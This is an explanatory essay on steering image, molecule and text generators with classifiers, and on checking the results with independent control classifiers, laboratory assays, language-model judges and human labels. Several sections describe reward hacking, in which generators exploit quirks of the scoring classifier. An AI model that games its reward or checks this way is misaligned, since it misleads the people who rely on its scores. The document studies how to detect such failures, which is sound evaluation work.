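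He and colleagues illustrate this with a small diffusion model whose data form several clusters, some of which have a high reward. DDPO failed to raise the reward when the KL penalty was strong, and collapsed onto a few of the clusters when it was weak. Adding the diversity term let the model find several high-reward clusters, including one that the starting model had rarely produced, and the full method found all the high-reward clusters. Because the reward in this example is also the goal, the generator has no false reward to exploit, and the experiment tests only collapse and exploration.

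When the reward contains errors, a diversity term may make adversarial samples more common, because one that scores highly and looks unlike the rest of its group gets the same extra weight as the distant corgi.

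## Checking outputs with classifiers that took no part in the steering

A training reward can't distinguish a good, unusual picture from an adversarial sample that happens to look unusual, but a second classifier might. This control classifier scores the outputs but has no part in steering, tuning or selecting them. If an output has the attribute, both classifiers should score it highly, whereas a mistake peculiar to the steering classifier should raise only that classifier's score.

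This check catches only mistakes that the two classifiers don't share. In the earlier worked example, genuine outputs have a steering score of 0.90 and rare errors score 0.99. Suppose the control classifier gives 0.90 to genuine outputs and shared errors, and 0.05 to everything else.

| Steering strength s | Attribute rate | Mean steering score | Mean control score, no errors shared | Half shared | All shared |
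|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 98.6% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 97.5% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 46.0% | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

If the control classifier shares no errors with the steering classifier, its score falls with the attribute rate. If they share half their errors, the control score still falls, but it understates the loss of the attribute. If they share all of them, the control score stays at 0.90 while the attribute almost disappears. A falling control score is therefore a warning, but a steady one is reassuring only to the extent that the two classifiers' errors are independent.

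How many errors two classifiers share depends on how they differ.

| What differs | Errors the control can expose | Errors that probably stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of one training run | Wrong labels, gaps and shortcuts in the training data |
| Training examples | Accidents of one sample of data | Shortcuts present in both samples |
| Architecture or input features | Weaknesses of one design | Wrong labels and shortcuts in shared data |
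| Kind of evidence, such as a laboratory measurement | Most errors of learned classifiers | Errors of the measurement |

If the steering classifier relies on grass to recognise corgis, as in the earlier example, a control classifier trained on corgis photographed indoors could expose the error. Retraining the steering classifier with another seed or on another random half of the same collection won't expose it, because the photographs still show grass. A different architecture trained on those photographs will probably learn the same shortcut.

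### One steering classifier and two controls

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, applied this idea to drug design, using three proteins that drugs act on: JAK2, EGFR and the dopamine receptor DRD2. For each protein, they took molecules with known activity from ChEMBL, a public database, and split them at random into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules.

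The steering classifier was trained on one half of the data. A seed control was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and a data control was trained on the other half. All three were random forests, which are collections of decision trees, and the score was the share of trees that classified a molecule as active. The input was a fingerprint of 1,024 yes-or-no entries that record which small fragments a molecule contains.

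Three generators then searched for molecules with high steering scores. The first was a genetic algorithm that changes and recombines molecules and keeps the best. The second was a neural network that writes molecules as text and trains repeatedly on its own highest-scoring ones. The third searched a separate network's latent codes using a swarm of points that share information. Each generator ran ten times per target.

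The steering score rose throughout, while both control scores levelled off at much lower values and sometimes fell. The gap was larger for the data control, according to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper. The generated molecules also resembled the half of the data used to train the steering classifier more than the other half. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks specific to the steering classifier and its training data. They advised stopping the search when the control scores stop rising.

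Many high-scoring molecules were also chemically poor, with reactive groups, nitrogen–fluorine bonds or long chains that were impractical to make. The usual metrics for molecule generators would have revealed little. According to the same summary, a trivial program that inserts one carbon atom into a training molecule scored 1.000 for validity, 0.999 for uniqueness and 1.000 for novelty.

### Disagreement that existed before steering

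In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) object that the conclusion depends on an untested assumption that ordinary molecules with high steering scores also have high control scores. If they don't, a gap between the two scores will appear no matter how well the generator works.

Molecules that score very high on one imperfect classifier tend to score closer to average on another, even when no model was steered to produce them. Suppose two classifiers' scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5 among ordinary molecules. Molecules that score 3 standard deviations above average on one classifier will then score, on average, only 1.5 above on the other.

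The datasets made disagreement between classifiers likely. EGFR had 842 molecules, of which 40 were active, so each half contained about 20 active molecules. DRD2 had 59 active molecules out of 842, and JAK2 had 140 out of 667. Two classifiers trained on such data can have about the same overall accuracy and still give their highest scores to different molecules.

To check, Langevin and colleagues set aside 10% of each dataset before training any classifier, then compared the three scores on those molecules. The comparison didn't require activity labels, so they could add close chemical variants to get about ten times as many molecules. The average difference between the steering score and the data control score grew with the steering score, reaching about 0.3 at the highest steering scores. For EGFR, the highest steering scores were between 0.5 and 0.6, and the data control gave those molecules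 less than 0.2. In two of the three datasets, the top-scoring molecules were already more similar to the steering classifier's half of the data than to the other half.

Comparing control scores at equal steering scores therefore separates the two explanations. Suppose set-aside molecules with steering scores of 0.5 to 0.6 average 0.18 on the control. If generated molecules in the same range also average about 0.18, the disagreement already present between the classifiers explains the gap. If they average 0.05, the generator is producing molecules that mislead the steering classifier more than the set-aside ones do.

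Langevin and colleagues made this comparison throughout each search. They used the set-aside molecules to estimate the range in which 95% of control scores should fall, given the steering scores the generator had reached. The control curves never dropped below that range.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the range appears to describe the scores of single molecules, while the curves show averages over many. If single scores commonly run from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.2, a generator whose molecules average 0.05 would pass with a quarter of the expected average. There is also nothing to compare a generated molecule with when it outscores every set-aside one. The disagreement with the seed control did not grow with the steering score, so the pre-existing disagreement explains the data control's gap more convincingly than it explains the seed control's.

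Langevin and colleagues accept that generators may still exploit such quirks, but elsewhere they write that the explanation lies in the classifiers and not in exploitation. Their evidence supports the first, more cautious statement.

### When the classifiers agree

Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks in which the classifiers agreed from the start. For the first, they kept the JAK2 data but used 200 trees instead of 100 and required at least three training molecules, rather than one, in each final group of a tree, so that no tree could make a rule for a single molecule. For the second, they used a curated dataset for a different protein, ALDH1. They paired similar molecules and put one from each pair in each half of the dataset, giving 18 active and 46 inactive molecules per half.

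When the same three generators ran on these tasks, the steering and control scores stayed close. This supports the view that better-behaved classifiers remove most of the gap. But the experiment also changed the generators' starting point, from random ChEMBL molecules to the set-aside ones, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

Matching the halves also means that the two classifiers are trained on very similar data and are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a molecule is active. Some of the molecules were still poor. On both tasks, the text-writing network produced repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds. Langevin and colleagues conclude that bad chemistry and disagreement between classifiers are largely separate problems, and a control trained on the same kind of fingerprint is not designed to detect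 bad chemistry.

Their test also can't show that the steering score is reliable. Best-of-n selection and exact tilting treat all outputs with the same steering score alike, so among outputs scoring 0.99, the mix of genuine outputs and errors is the same after steering as before, and so is the average control score. In the worked example, steering at s = 100 would make the base model's existing errors so common that only 0.7% of outputs had the attribute, yet it would pass the test perfectly.

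So the dispute is mostly about the remedy. If generated molecules score worse on the control classifier than ordinary molecules with equal steering scores, keeping the generator closer to the data may help. If both groups score equally badly, the steering classifier needs more or better data, or the user should steer less. In both cases, someone who reads the steering score as the chance that a molecule is active will overestimate that chance.

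### How far errors transfer between image classifiers

A classifier that took no part in the steering may still fail to detect adversarial samples. Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, including networks with different architectures and training sets. They attribute this to the networks' near-linear behaviour and to the similar weights that similar networks learn when trained on the same task.

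The best evidence on guided pictures is the comparison by Dinh, Liu and Xu. The share of pictures recognised as the requested class was 28 percentage points lower with a seed control than with the guidance classifier. Part of this drop may reflect ordinary disagreement between classifiers rather than adversarial samples that failed to transfer, because two equally accurate classifiers don't accept exactly the same real photographs.

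The comparison that Langevin and colleagues made for molecules would help here. It would mean taking real photographs that the guidance classifier scored the same as the steered images, and counting how many the seed control accepted. If it accepted 70% of them, disagreement between the two classifiers on real photographs would account for nearly all of the drop. If it accepted 95%, most of the drop would need another explanation, such as steering that exploited the guidance classifier's errors.

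The pictures that the seed control accepted are also hard to interpret, because they may include adversarial samples that fooled both networks. ResNet152, the third network in that comparison, differs in more ways and accepted far fewer pictures, which could mean that it caught more errors or that it classifies slightly unusual pictures poorly. The natural-looking mislabelled pictures that Collins and colleagues made are probably the hardest for any control to detect, because a visible cue that misleads one classifier may well mislead others trained on the same photographs.

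### Unused rewards as controls

Researchers who train text-to-image models on a reward often score the results with rewards they left out of training. For example, *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) trains one model on PickScore and CLIPScore and evaluates it on HPS, ImageReward and UnifiedReward.

Most of these rewards are built on CLIP, so they are not fully independent. CLIPScore measures how well CLIP's features for a picture match those for its prompt. PickScore and HPS are CLIP models further trained on human preferences, and the common aesthetic score is a simple formula applied to CLIP's features. *ROCM* (2025) notes that ImageReward uses a different base network, BLIP. In the experiment above, HPS is therefore the control most closely related to the training rewards.

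In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that a gain was real by using rewards that played no part in training. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, where the reward is 1 if detectors confirm every object, count, colour and position in the prompt, and 0 otherwise.

| Model | GenEval | CLIPScore | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 0.289 | 22.67 |
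| After training | 0.97 | 0.316 | 22.28 |

They write that the rise in CLIPScore indicates that the GenEval gain "is not attributable to reward hacking". PickScore rose at first and fell later in training. They say it fell because it also measures general appeal, while GenEval favours simple pictures that its detector recognises easily.

The rise in CLIPScore is reasonable evidence that more of the named objects are present, because CLIPScore probably wouldn't have improved if the detector had been finding objects in meaningless patterns. The rise is much weaker evidence about counts and positions. *GenEval* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, compared both measures with human labels and found that GenEval agreed with people on counting 22 percentage points more often than CLIPScore did. Shen and colleagues attributed their failures with "left to" and "below" to CLIP itself.

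The model improved most on counting, where its score rose from 0.50 to 0.98, and on position, where it rose from 0.24 to 0.98. If the benchmark's six tasks count equally, these two account for nearly two thirds of the gain. CLIPScore could have risen because of gains on the other four tasks alone.

An experiment by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, shows why a rising score from a control classifier can't rule out damage. They trained FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO. One run used GenEval as the reward and another used a text-reading program. They scored the pictures with UnifiedReward, which played no part in either run and rates agreement with the prompt, coherence and style from 1 to 5.

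| Training reward | Stage | Reward | Agreement with the prompt | Coherence | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Before training | 0.62 | 3.30 | 3.62 | 3.24 |
| GenEval | Step 680 | 0.85 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.11 |
| GenEval | Step 920 | 0.89 | 3.45 | 3.51 | 3.09 |
| Text reading | Before training | 0.58 | 3.26 | 3.76 | 3.26 |
| Text reading | Step 160 | 0.87 | 3.29 | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| Text reading | Step 400 | 0.95 | 3.12 | 3.71 | 3.05 |

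By step 920, the GenEval pictures had become almost flat drawings, and Wang and colleagues call the model severely hacked. But its score for agreement with the prompt was still rising. GenEval prompts, such as "a photo of two trains", name objects and little else, so a picture can lose nearly all its detail and still match. The text-reading prompts describe whole scenes, and on those the same score fell once huge lettering had crowded out everything else. Scoring the GenEval model on more detailed prompts would therefore have been a better test.

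The pictures in the GenEval run were probably more often degenerate than adversarial. The attribute rate may really have gone up for a user who only wants two trains. Lee and colleagues can reasonably say that their model learned something about the prompts, but the rise in CLIPScore doesn't show that the model avoided this kind of damage. They measured diversity only in their other experiments, so the GenEval run could have lost variety without their noticing.

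A small fall in a control can also accompany a large loss of quality. By step 400 of the text-reading run, coherence had fallen by only 0.05 and style by 0.20. When 21 people picked the best of four pictures for quality, they chose that model's picture 8% of the time and the original model's 33%. The modest drop in PickScore may therefore reflect a larger loss of quality than its size suggests. Lee and colleagues are more careful in their list of limitations, where they say their method does not eliminate reward hacking.

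### When the steering classifier is too strict

A classifier can also reject outputs that have the attribute, and a control can help find them. Wang and colleagues show a picture whose slanted lettering was correct to a human reader, but the text-reading program scored it only 0.50. Flow-GRPO learned to draw large, upright letters, which scored 1.0. Some of the increase in reward therefore came from making the letters easier for the program to read, with no improvement in spelling.

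GenEval seems to have a similar problem. *EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for following complex prompts, calls the original benchmark largely saturated and affected by drift, meaning that its detectors no longer suit newer models' pictures. GPT-5.5 rated some of the pictures that GenEval had rejected as correct, including on counting and position. GPT-5.5 is also a learned judge, so the disagreement doesn't show which was right.

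When a score like GenEval is used as a reward, the detector's strictness matters most near the top of the scale, so the last few points most need a control. If GenEval wrongly rejected 5% of correct pictures in an ordinary style, a model that always followed its prompts in that style would score 0.95. To reach 0.97, it would have to change its style to suit the detector.

### Laboratory assays

For molecules, the most independent control is an assay, a laboratory measurement of what the molecule does. An assay doesn't use the fingerprint, so a combination of fragments that misleads a random forest has no special effect on the measurement. Both molecule papers evaluated their results by computer. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* reports that, when Renz and colleagues wrote, only a handful of studies had shown that generated molecules were active in the laboratory.

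Assaying a few molecules can be enough to refute a high classifier score. Suppose a generator's outputs average 0.9 on the steering classifier, and chemists make 20 chosen at random and find none active. If 14% or more of the generator's outputs were active, a sample of 20 would contain no active molecules less than 5% of the time, so the result rules out a rate of 90%. But 20 molecules are too few to distinguish a rate of 40% from one of 50%.

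The way molecules are chosen for testing matters as much as the number tested. Chemists can test only molecules they can make, and steered generators often propose ones that nobody can make. Suppose chemists can make 200 of 1,000 outputs, test 50 of those at random and find 20 active. The hit rate is 40%, which suggests that about 80 of the 200 are active, or 8% of all outputs. Testing only the molecules with the best control scores would raise the hit rate further but provide little evidence about the generator. A fair comparison also needs molecules from the unsteered generator, made and tested in the same way.

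Assays also produce errors, and classifiers trained on the results learn them. Langevin and colleagues list molecules with questionable DRD2 activity that are labelled active in the database. The ALDH1 data came from a collection whose makers had removed false positives and measurement artefacts. If an artefact in one assay produced the training labels, repeating that assay could confirm the steering classifier's mistake, and only a different kind of assay would expose it.

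### How a control is used up

A control stops being independent once its score influences which outputs, settings or checkpoints the user keeps. The clearest case is when the user discards the outputs it rejects. In the worked example at s = 50, 46% of outputs have the attribute and 54% are errors. If the control also wrongly accepts a fifth of those errors, discarding everything it rejects raises the attribute rate from 46% to 81%. But the control accepts all the remaining outputs, so it can no longer be used to detect the 19% that are errors.

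Tuning has a weaker effect of the same kind. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good settings, each with a true control score of 0.60 and a random measurement error of about 0.02. The best of the 20 will score about 0.64 on average, by luck. Measuring the chosen setting again on new prompts removes this luck, but it doesn't correct errors in the control itself, which may have influenced the choice of setting.

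*MIRA* (2025), for example, steers an image model to make darker pictures of animals. A completely black picture would meet that goal, so the paper uses CLIPScore to check that the animal is still there. It also justifies its choice of penalty strength by plotting CLIPScore and darkness for several values. This is a sensible way to choose the strength, but it means CLIPScore is no longer an independent check on the chosen setting.

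The same happened to UnifiedReward in *GDRO*. Wang and colleagues combined it with the training reward into a "corrected score", and their main comparison uses the settings that did best on that score. For GenEval, they left out agreement with the prompt after seeing that it rose as the pictures got worse. They had a good reason, but the corrected score is no longer independent evidence that their method does less damage than Flow-GRPO, and the human comparison is better evidence.

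A control used for early stopping is also no longer an independent check on the final model. If a developer follows the advice of Renz and colleagues and stops when the control scores level off, those scores have determined which model is kept. The advice is still good, but the developer needs a separate control to evaluate the final result. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) partly does this. It monitors PickScore while training on GenEval or on text, and evaluates image quality with HPS, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. HPS and PickScore both use CLIP, so ImageReward is probably more informative than HPS for the final check.

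To keep the final control classifier independent of the steering, a developer should choose it before steering begins, along with the prompts, the number of outputs and the result that would count as failure. The control should then score a random, unfiltered sample of the finished generator's outputs once. It should also score real examples that received the same scores from the steering classifier, to show whether the two classifiers disagree as much on real examples as on generated ones. If the developer changes the generator because of a bad result, the control has been used for tuning, and the next version needs a new one.

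Splitting a small dataset among several classifiers weakens each of them. Dividing the 40 active EGFR molecules among a steering classifier, a control classifier for deciding when to stop and another for the final check would leave about 13 for each, and all three would be worse. Langevin and colleagues raise this objection even to holding out half the data. With so few molecules, it may be better to train the steering classifier on nearly all of them and save the money for assays.

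## Human labels as the test of the attribute

An assay measures a molecule's activity directly instead of predicting it from the molecule's fingerprint. For text, the closest equivalent is a person who reads an output and decides whether it has the attribute. Reading is slow and expensive, so researchers usually score steered text with a classifier or another language model and ask people to label only a sample. They can use those labels to estimate directly how often the outputs have the attribute, or to check how far to trust the automatic scores.

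### Steering text with a classifier

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers called hidden activations, then uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token. Unlike words, activations can change by any amount, so they can be adjusted by following a gradient. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) introduced PPLM, which trains a small classifier to predict the attribute from the activations, then shifts the activations along the classifier's gradient before the model writes each token. The language model's weights stay the same, and the classifier can be a single layer with 100,000 times fewer parameters than the language model.

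According to *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020), PPLM follows a second gradient towards text that is likely under the unmodified model. This gradient represents the p(x) term in Bayes' rule. To further guard against adversarial text, PPLM blends the new token probabilities with the original ones.

### Toxicity scores and human ratings

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested three ways to make a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic. The first was PPLM. The second was a test filter, a small best-of-n selection that draws up to four continuations of a prompt and keeps the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none is below that threshold. The third was a training filter, which removes documents with high toxicity scores from the training data. The strictest version kept only 22% of the documents.

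Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments, scored the results. The test filter used a different classifier, so Perspective could serve as a control for it, but the training filter used Perspective itself. The table's two middle columns give the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5. The last column gives the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings on a separate sample of longer texts.

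| Model | Toxic prompts | Other prompts | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 87% | 44% | 0.49 |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% | 0.59 |
| Test filter | 31% | 5% | 0.35 |
| Training filter | 41% | 17% | 0.30 |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 8% | 1% | 0.49 |

Welbl and colleagues collected labels for 300 continuations per model, each from at least three people in a pool of 49. Because high-scoring texts are rare after detoxification, the researchers included extra ones in the sample, then weighted them down to their real share in the analysis.

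On average, people also rated the steered text as less toxic, and their ratings mostly fell along with Perspective's scores. The average included texts that Perspective scored low at full weight, so any toxic text it missed would have raised the average. This is good evidence that the methods reduced toxicity, at least on average.

High Perspective scores became much less reliable after steering. Human ratings of continuations that scored above 0.75 were far below the scores, and the gap grew with stronger steering. After the strongest interventions, most texts that Perspective scored as toxic were harmless. One that scored 0.95 advertised lessons in double bass and bassoon. Only three texts remained in the highest score band when all three methods were combined, so the evidence about the strongest steering is the most limited.

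The intended attribute here is non-toxicity, so non-toxic texts with high toxicity scores make the steered model look worse than it is. An adversarial sample would be a toxic text with a low toxicity score.

As steering makes toxic text rarer, most of a classifier's flags can become false alarms even if the classifier is as accurate as before, just as most of the selected pictures were mistakes when corgis were rare. If a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones, 83% of its flags are correct when 10% of the texts are toxic, but only 18% are correct once steering has cut the toxic share to 0.5%. After that, lowering the flagged share mostly means removing harmless text.

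The drop in correlation from 0.49 to 0.17 is harder to interpret. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a study of rhetorical steering, points out that low variation among outputs is enough by itself to lower rank correlation. One of the methods, PPLM, raised the correlation instead, although Welbl and colleagues had removed its most repetitive texts before anyone rated them.

### Side effects of detoxification

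Perspective did not flag harmless texts at random. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unsteered model's texts, but in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. When the model was trained on the most strictly filtered data, the word appeared in 30.2% of its high-scoring texts. Steering a model further to lower these scores would probably make it write less about gay people, even in harmless texts.

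Welbl and colleagues found signs of this in the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives real text a higher probability. Training on filtered data raised the loss on all kinds of text, but more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. Filtering also made the model worse in general, with a loss about the same as that of an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from long passages, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

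Loss can miss such damage too. Suppose a test filter lets through text it dislikes with a probability of at least ε. The filter then multiplies a document's probability by no less than ε, so over n tokens the loss per token rises by at most

−log(ε) / n

For ε = 10^−8 and a document of 1,000 tokens, the limit is 0.018. A filter that blocked almost every text about actresses would barely change the loss on those texts, even though users would almost never see one.

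Automatic scores also differed between dialects. When the prompts were tweets, the training-filtered model produced at least one high-scoring continuation for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% in White-aligned English. Human raters found similar toxicity for both, with averages of 0.02 and 0.04 and standard errors about as large as the averages. With 100 texts per group, the study could have missed a small difference, but the human ratings don't support the difference in the automatic scores.

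### Later checks of detoxified text

In *Whispering Experts* (2024), five people compared each pair of continuations from seven language models, one generated with and one without a detoxification method that adjusts individual neurons. Coherence dropped more often in the pairs where toxicity had fallen, so part of the apparent reduction in toxicity may have come from text with less content of any kind.

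*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) contains the closest recent check. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues rated 200 texts from a toxicity-removal experiment and compared their ratings with those of a language model. On a scale from 0 to 2, the ratings matched for 172 texts and differed by one point for the other 28. This agreement looks much better than in the 2021 results but doesn't contradict them, because the comparison used a large language model instead of Perspective and measured agreement over all 200 texts rather than only the few that still looked toxic after strong steering.

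Some studies check one automatic detector against another. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) found that Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, ranked outputs almost exactly as Perspective did, and concluded that its results reflect genuine toxicity. But the two detectors may share mistakes, such as treating identity terms as a sign of toxicity. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) warns that Perspective's scores can change over time, so results from different years may not be comparable.

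### K-Steering and its judge

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, extend the idea behind PPLM to several attributes at once. Their method, K-Steering, trains one classifier with two hidden layers to recognise K styles from a language model's activations a. It then changes the activations to

a − α ∇L(a)

where α is the steering strength and L is the average logit of the styles to avoid minus the average logit of the styles to produce. If there is nothing to avoid, this gradient is open to Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to logit gradients. With styles on both sides, a function added to every logit cancels.

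Oozeer and colleagues steered three language models towards up to three styles at a time, drawn from either six conversational tones or ten debating styles. They compared K-Steering with CAA, which adds the average difference between the activations of texts with and without the style. They measured success with a second classifier, trained on the model's final layer. They didn't use its gradients for steering, but they did use it to choose which layer to steer, so it was not a fully independent control.

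They then checked this classifier against a language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini, which scored text by following written instructions. In each of 15 combinations of model, dataset and number of target styles, they picked the styles for which the classifier's scores differed most between the methods. The judge scored 100 texts from each method from 0 to 10 for the presence of those styles. K-Steering scored best with the classifier in all 15 cases and with the judge in 10: 8 of the 10 cases with one or two target styles, but only 2 of the 5 with three.

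Oozeer and colleagues take the judge's agreement with the classifier in 10 of 15 cases as support for the classifier, but this support is weak. Random guessing would agree with the classifier at least that often 15% of the time, and these were the cases where the classifier's scores showed the clearest differences. In four of the ten agreements, the judge's average scores differed by no more than 0.2 points out of 10.

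The disagreement between the classifier and the judge was sharpest for single debating styles in Llama-3.2-3B. On average, K-Steering raised the classifier's probability for the target style by 0.56, and CAA raised it by 0.02. Yet for the style with the biggest difference in classifier probability, the judge gave K-Steering's texts 3.7 and CAA's 3.8. A score of 5 meant that the style was "somewhat present, but not in a salient way", and K-Steering's average was below 5 in 14 of the 15 cases.

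The judge's instructions were to consider only whether the style was present and to ignore factual correctness. That is reasonable for a casual tone, but a text full of invented studies could score 10 for "empirical grounding", a debating style that means relying on data and studies. Another GPT-4o-mini judge, used to set the steering strength, scored coherence and also ignored factual correctness. A user who wants arguments grounded in real evidence would need someone to look up the studies.

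When the classifier and the judge disagree, it takes human labels to settle which was right.

### How well judges agree with people

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models, found that when a judge gave a response one overall rating for both an instruction and a target concept, it usually overlooked a missing concept if the response followed the instruction. In AxBench, the judge therefore rates the concept, the instruction and fluency separately. Fluency is included because a model can score well on the concept by producing related fragments that make no sense to a reader.

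The concept question, as printed in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), has the judge decide whether the concept is present "without regard for grammar or logical coherence". AxBench combines the concept rating with two others, each from 0 to 2, by taking their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. Someone who reports only the concept rating leaves out the part of the score that detects degenerate text.

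Macocco and colleagues report that a model steered towards "carrot" kept writing "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." This text scores well on the concept because it is about carrots, but nobody would want it. Many studies try to detect this kind of damage with perplexity, a measure of how predictable text is. Across 48 combinations of model and method, perplexity had no correlation with judged fluency, because repetition is easy to predict. The share of distinct words in a text had a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency.

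Macocco and colleagues also rated 1,200 texts themselves without knowing which model or method had produced them. They measured their agreement with the judge by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.78 for the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction. In 55 cases, the judge and the rater scored the concept at opposite ends of the scale. The raters followed the same instructions as the judge, so a high kappa shows that the judge applied the rubric much as people do, but it can't show whether the rubric describes success.

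Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, counted a steered text as a success only if it both showed the concept and answered the prompt coherently. Among 1.4 million texts, stronger steering always reduced the share without the concept and increased the share of incoherent ones, so the success rate rose and then fell. This also happened when the steering direction was the weights of a linear classifier. Averaged over all strengths, that method succeeded in 11% to 23% of attempts, depending on the model. The labels came from a judge, but they agreed well with human labels for 600 of the texts (kappa of 0.83).

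*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways to control two language models and found the same trade-off. Any method that changed activations and expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects overall.

Judges match human ratings more closely for some attributes than others. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), people scored 432 steered texts. Their agreement with the judge, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.92 for narrowly defined concepts and 0.83 for the broadest. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), a judge matched human decisions 85% of the time on whether steering had made a model explore several ways of checking its answer, but 75% of the time for planning. Agreement can also depend on which model wrote the text. *From Geometry to Behavior*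 reports correlations between judge and raters of 0.81 for one model's analogies and 0.50 for another's, although the second model's outputs also varied less, which can lower a correlation.

A judge's overall agreement with human labels can hide a high error rate on one label. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two authors checked 100 steered texts and agreed with 99% of the judge's "formal" labels but only 55% of its "informal" ones. Suppose a developer steers a model to write informally and this judge calls 90% of the outputs informal. If the same rates hold, only about 50% of the outputs are actually informal (0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 1%). The true agreement rates might be lower, because the two authors saw the judge's label before deciding whether they agreed.

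Two judges can also give similar averages while disagreeing on individual labels. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) scored its main method with judges from two companies, and their totals were 15.25% and 15.42%. The judges agreed on only 73% of individual comparisons, excluding ties. Such judges may rank steering methods correctly and still be poor at deciding whether a given text has the attribute.

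Some validations are too small to provide much evidence. *MetaSteer* (2026) compared its judge with one postgraduate student on 50 texts and found moderately strong agreement of about 0.70. A sample this small could easily miss a judge's rare errors, and strong steering may make those errors common.

### From accepted outputs to the attribute rate

Even an accurate judge doesn't report the attribute rate directly. Let p be the attribute rate, Se the share of outputs with the attribute that the judge accepts (its sensitivity), and Sp the share of outputs without it that the judge rejects (its specificity). The share of all outputs that the judge accepts is then

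q = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the steered outputs and Se is 0.95. The last column shows what happens if it accepts 92% instead.

| Sp | Attribute rate if q = 0.90 | Attribute rate if q = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 94% | 97% |
| 0.40 | 86% | 91% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 40% |

The same 90% acceptance rate can thus mean that nearly every output has the attribute or that none does. When Sp is 0.10, no correction can make the judge useful, because it accepts almost everything and a two-point rise in acceptance raises the estimated share of outputs with the attribute by 40 points.

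Sp has to be measured on steered outputs, because steering changes the kinds of output that lack the attribute. In the earlier worked example, the base model produces 89.9% ordinary misses and 0.1% outputs that fool the steering classifier. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of genuine outputs and rejects 95% of ordinary misses, but rejects only 10% of the outputs that fool the classifier. Its Sp on the base model's outputs is 94.9%. At steering strength 50, no ordinary misses remain, 54% of outputs fool the classifier, and Sp is 10%. The judge accepts 92.3% of these outputs. A developer who uses the Sp measured before steering would calculate an attribute rate of 97%, when the true rate is 46%.

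Se can also change, for example if steering exaggerates the attribute and makes it easier to recognise. Both numbers therefore need measuring again at each steering strength. The 55% for "informal" labels can't replace either of them, because it is the share of accepted outputs that were right, which depends on how common the attribute was in that sample.

### A labelling study, step by step

A developer could use the following study to measure how often a steered model produces the attribute and how that rate changes with steering strength.

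1. Define the attribute in writing, with rulings on borderline cases, and try the definition on some spare texts.
2. Choose the prompts and several steering strengths, including zero. Draw outputs at random at each strength, using the same prompts, and discard none.
3. Shuffle the outputs and hide the strength, the method and every automatic score from the raters.
4. Have at least three people label each output, with one question about the attribute and separate ones about quality.
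5. Label extra outputs from among those with the highest steering scores, and weight the results.
6. Measure how far the raters agree.
7. Calculate the attribute rate at each strength, with an interval.

Raters need a definition of the attribute because they will otherwise supply their own. Welbl and colleagues' raters could not tell whether sarcasm, news about a war, or a toxic remark quoted to criticise it should count as toxic.

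Comparing steered outputs with an unsteered baseline shows how much steering added. If 85% of steered outputs are polite but 80% already were without steering, steering has had little effect. Fan and colleagues therefore excluded prompt-concept pairs on which the unsteered model already succeeded.

Discarding damaged outputs before labelling would hide one of the failures the study is meant to find. Welbl and colleagues' raters found the steered texts almost as grammatical and comprehensible as the unsteered ones, but the most repetitive PPLM texts had already been removed from the sample, so this result can't show how often PPLM's output degenerates.

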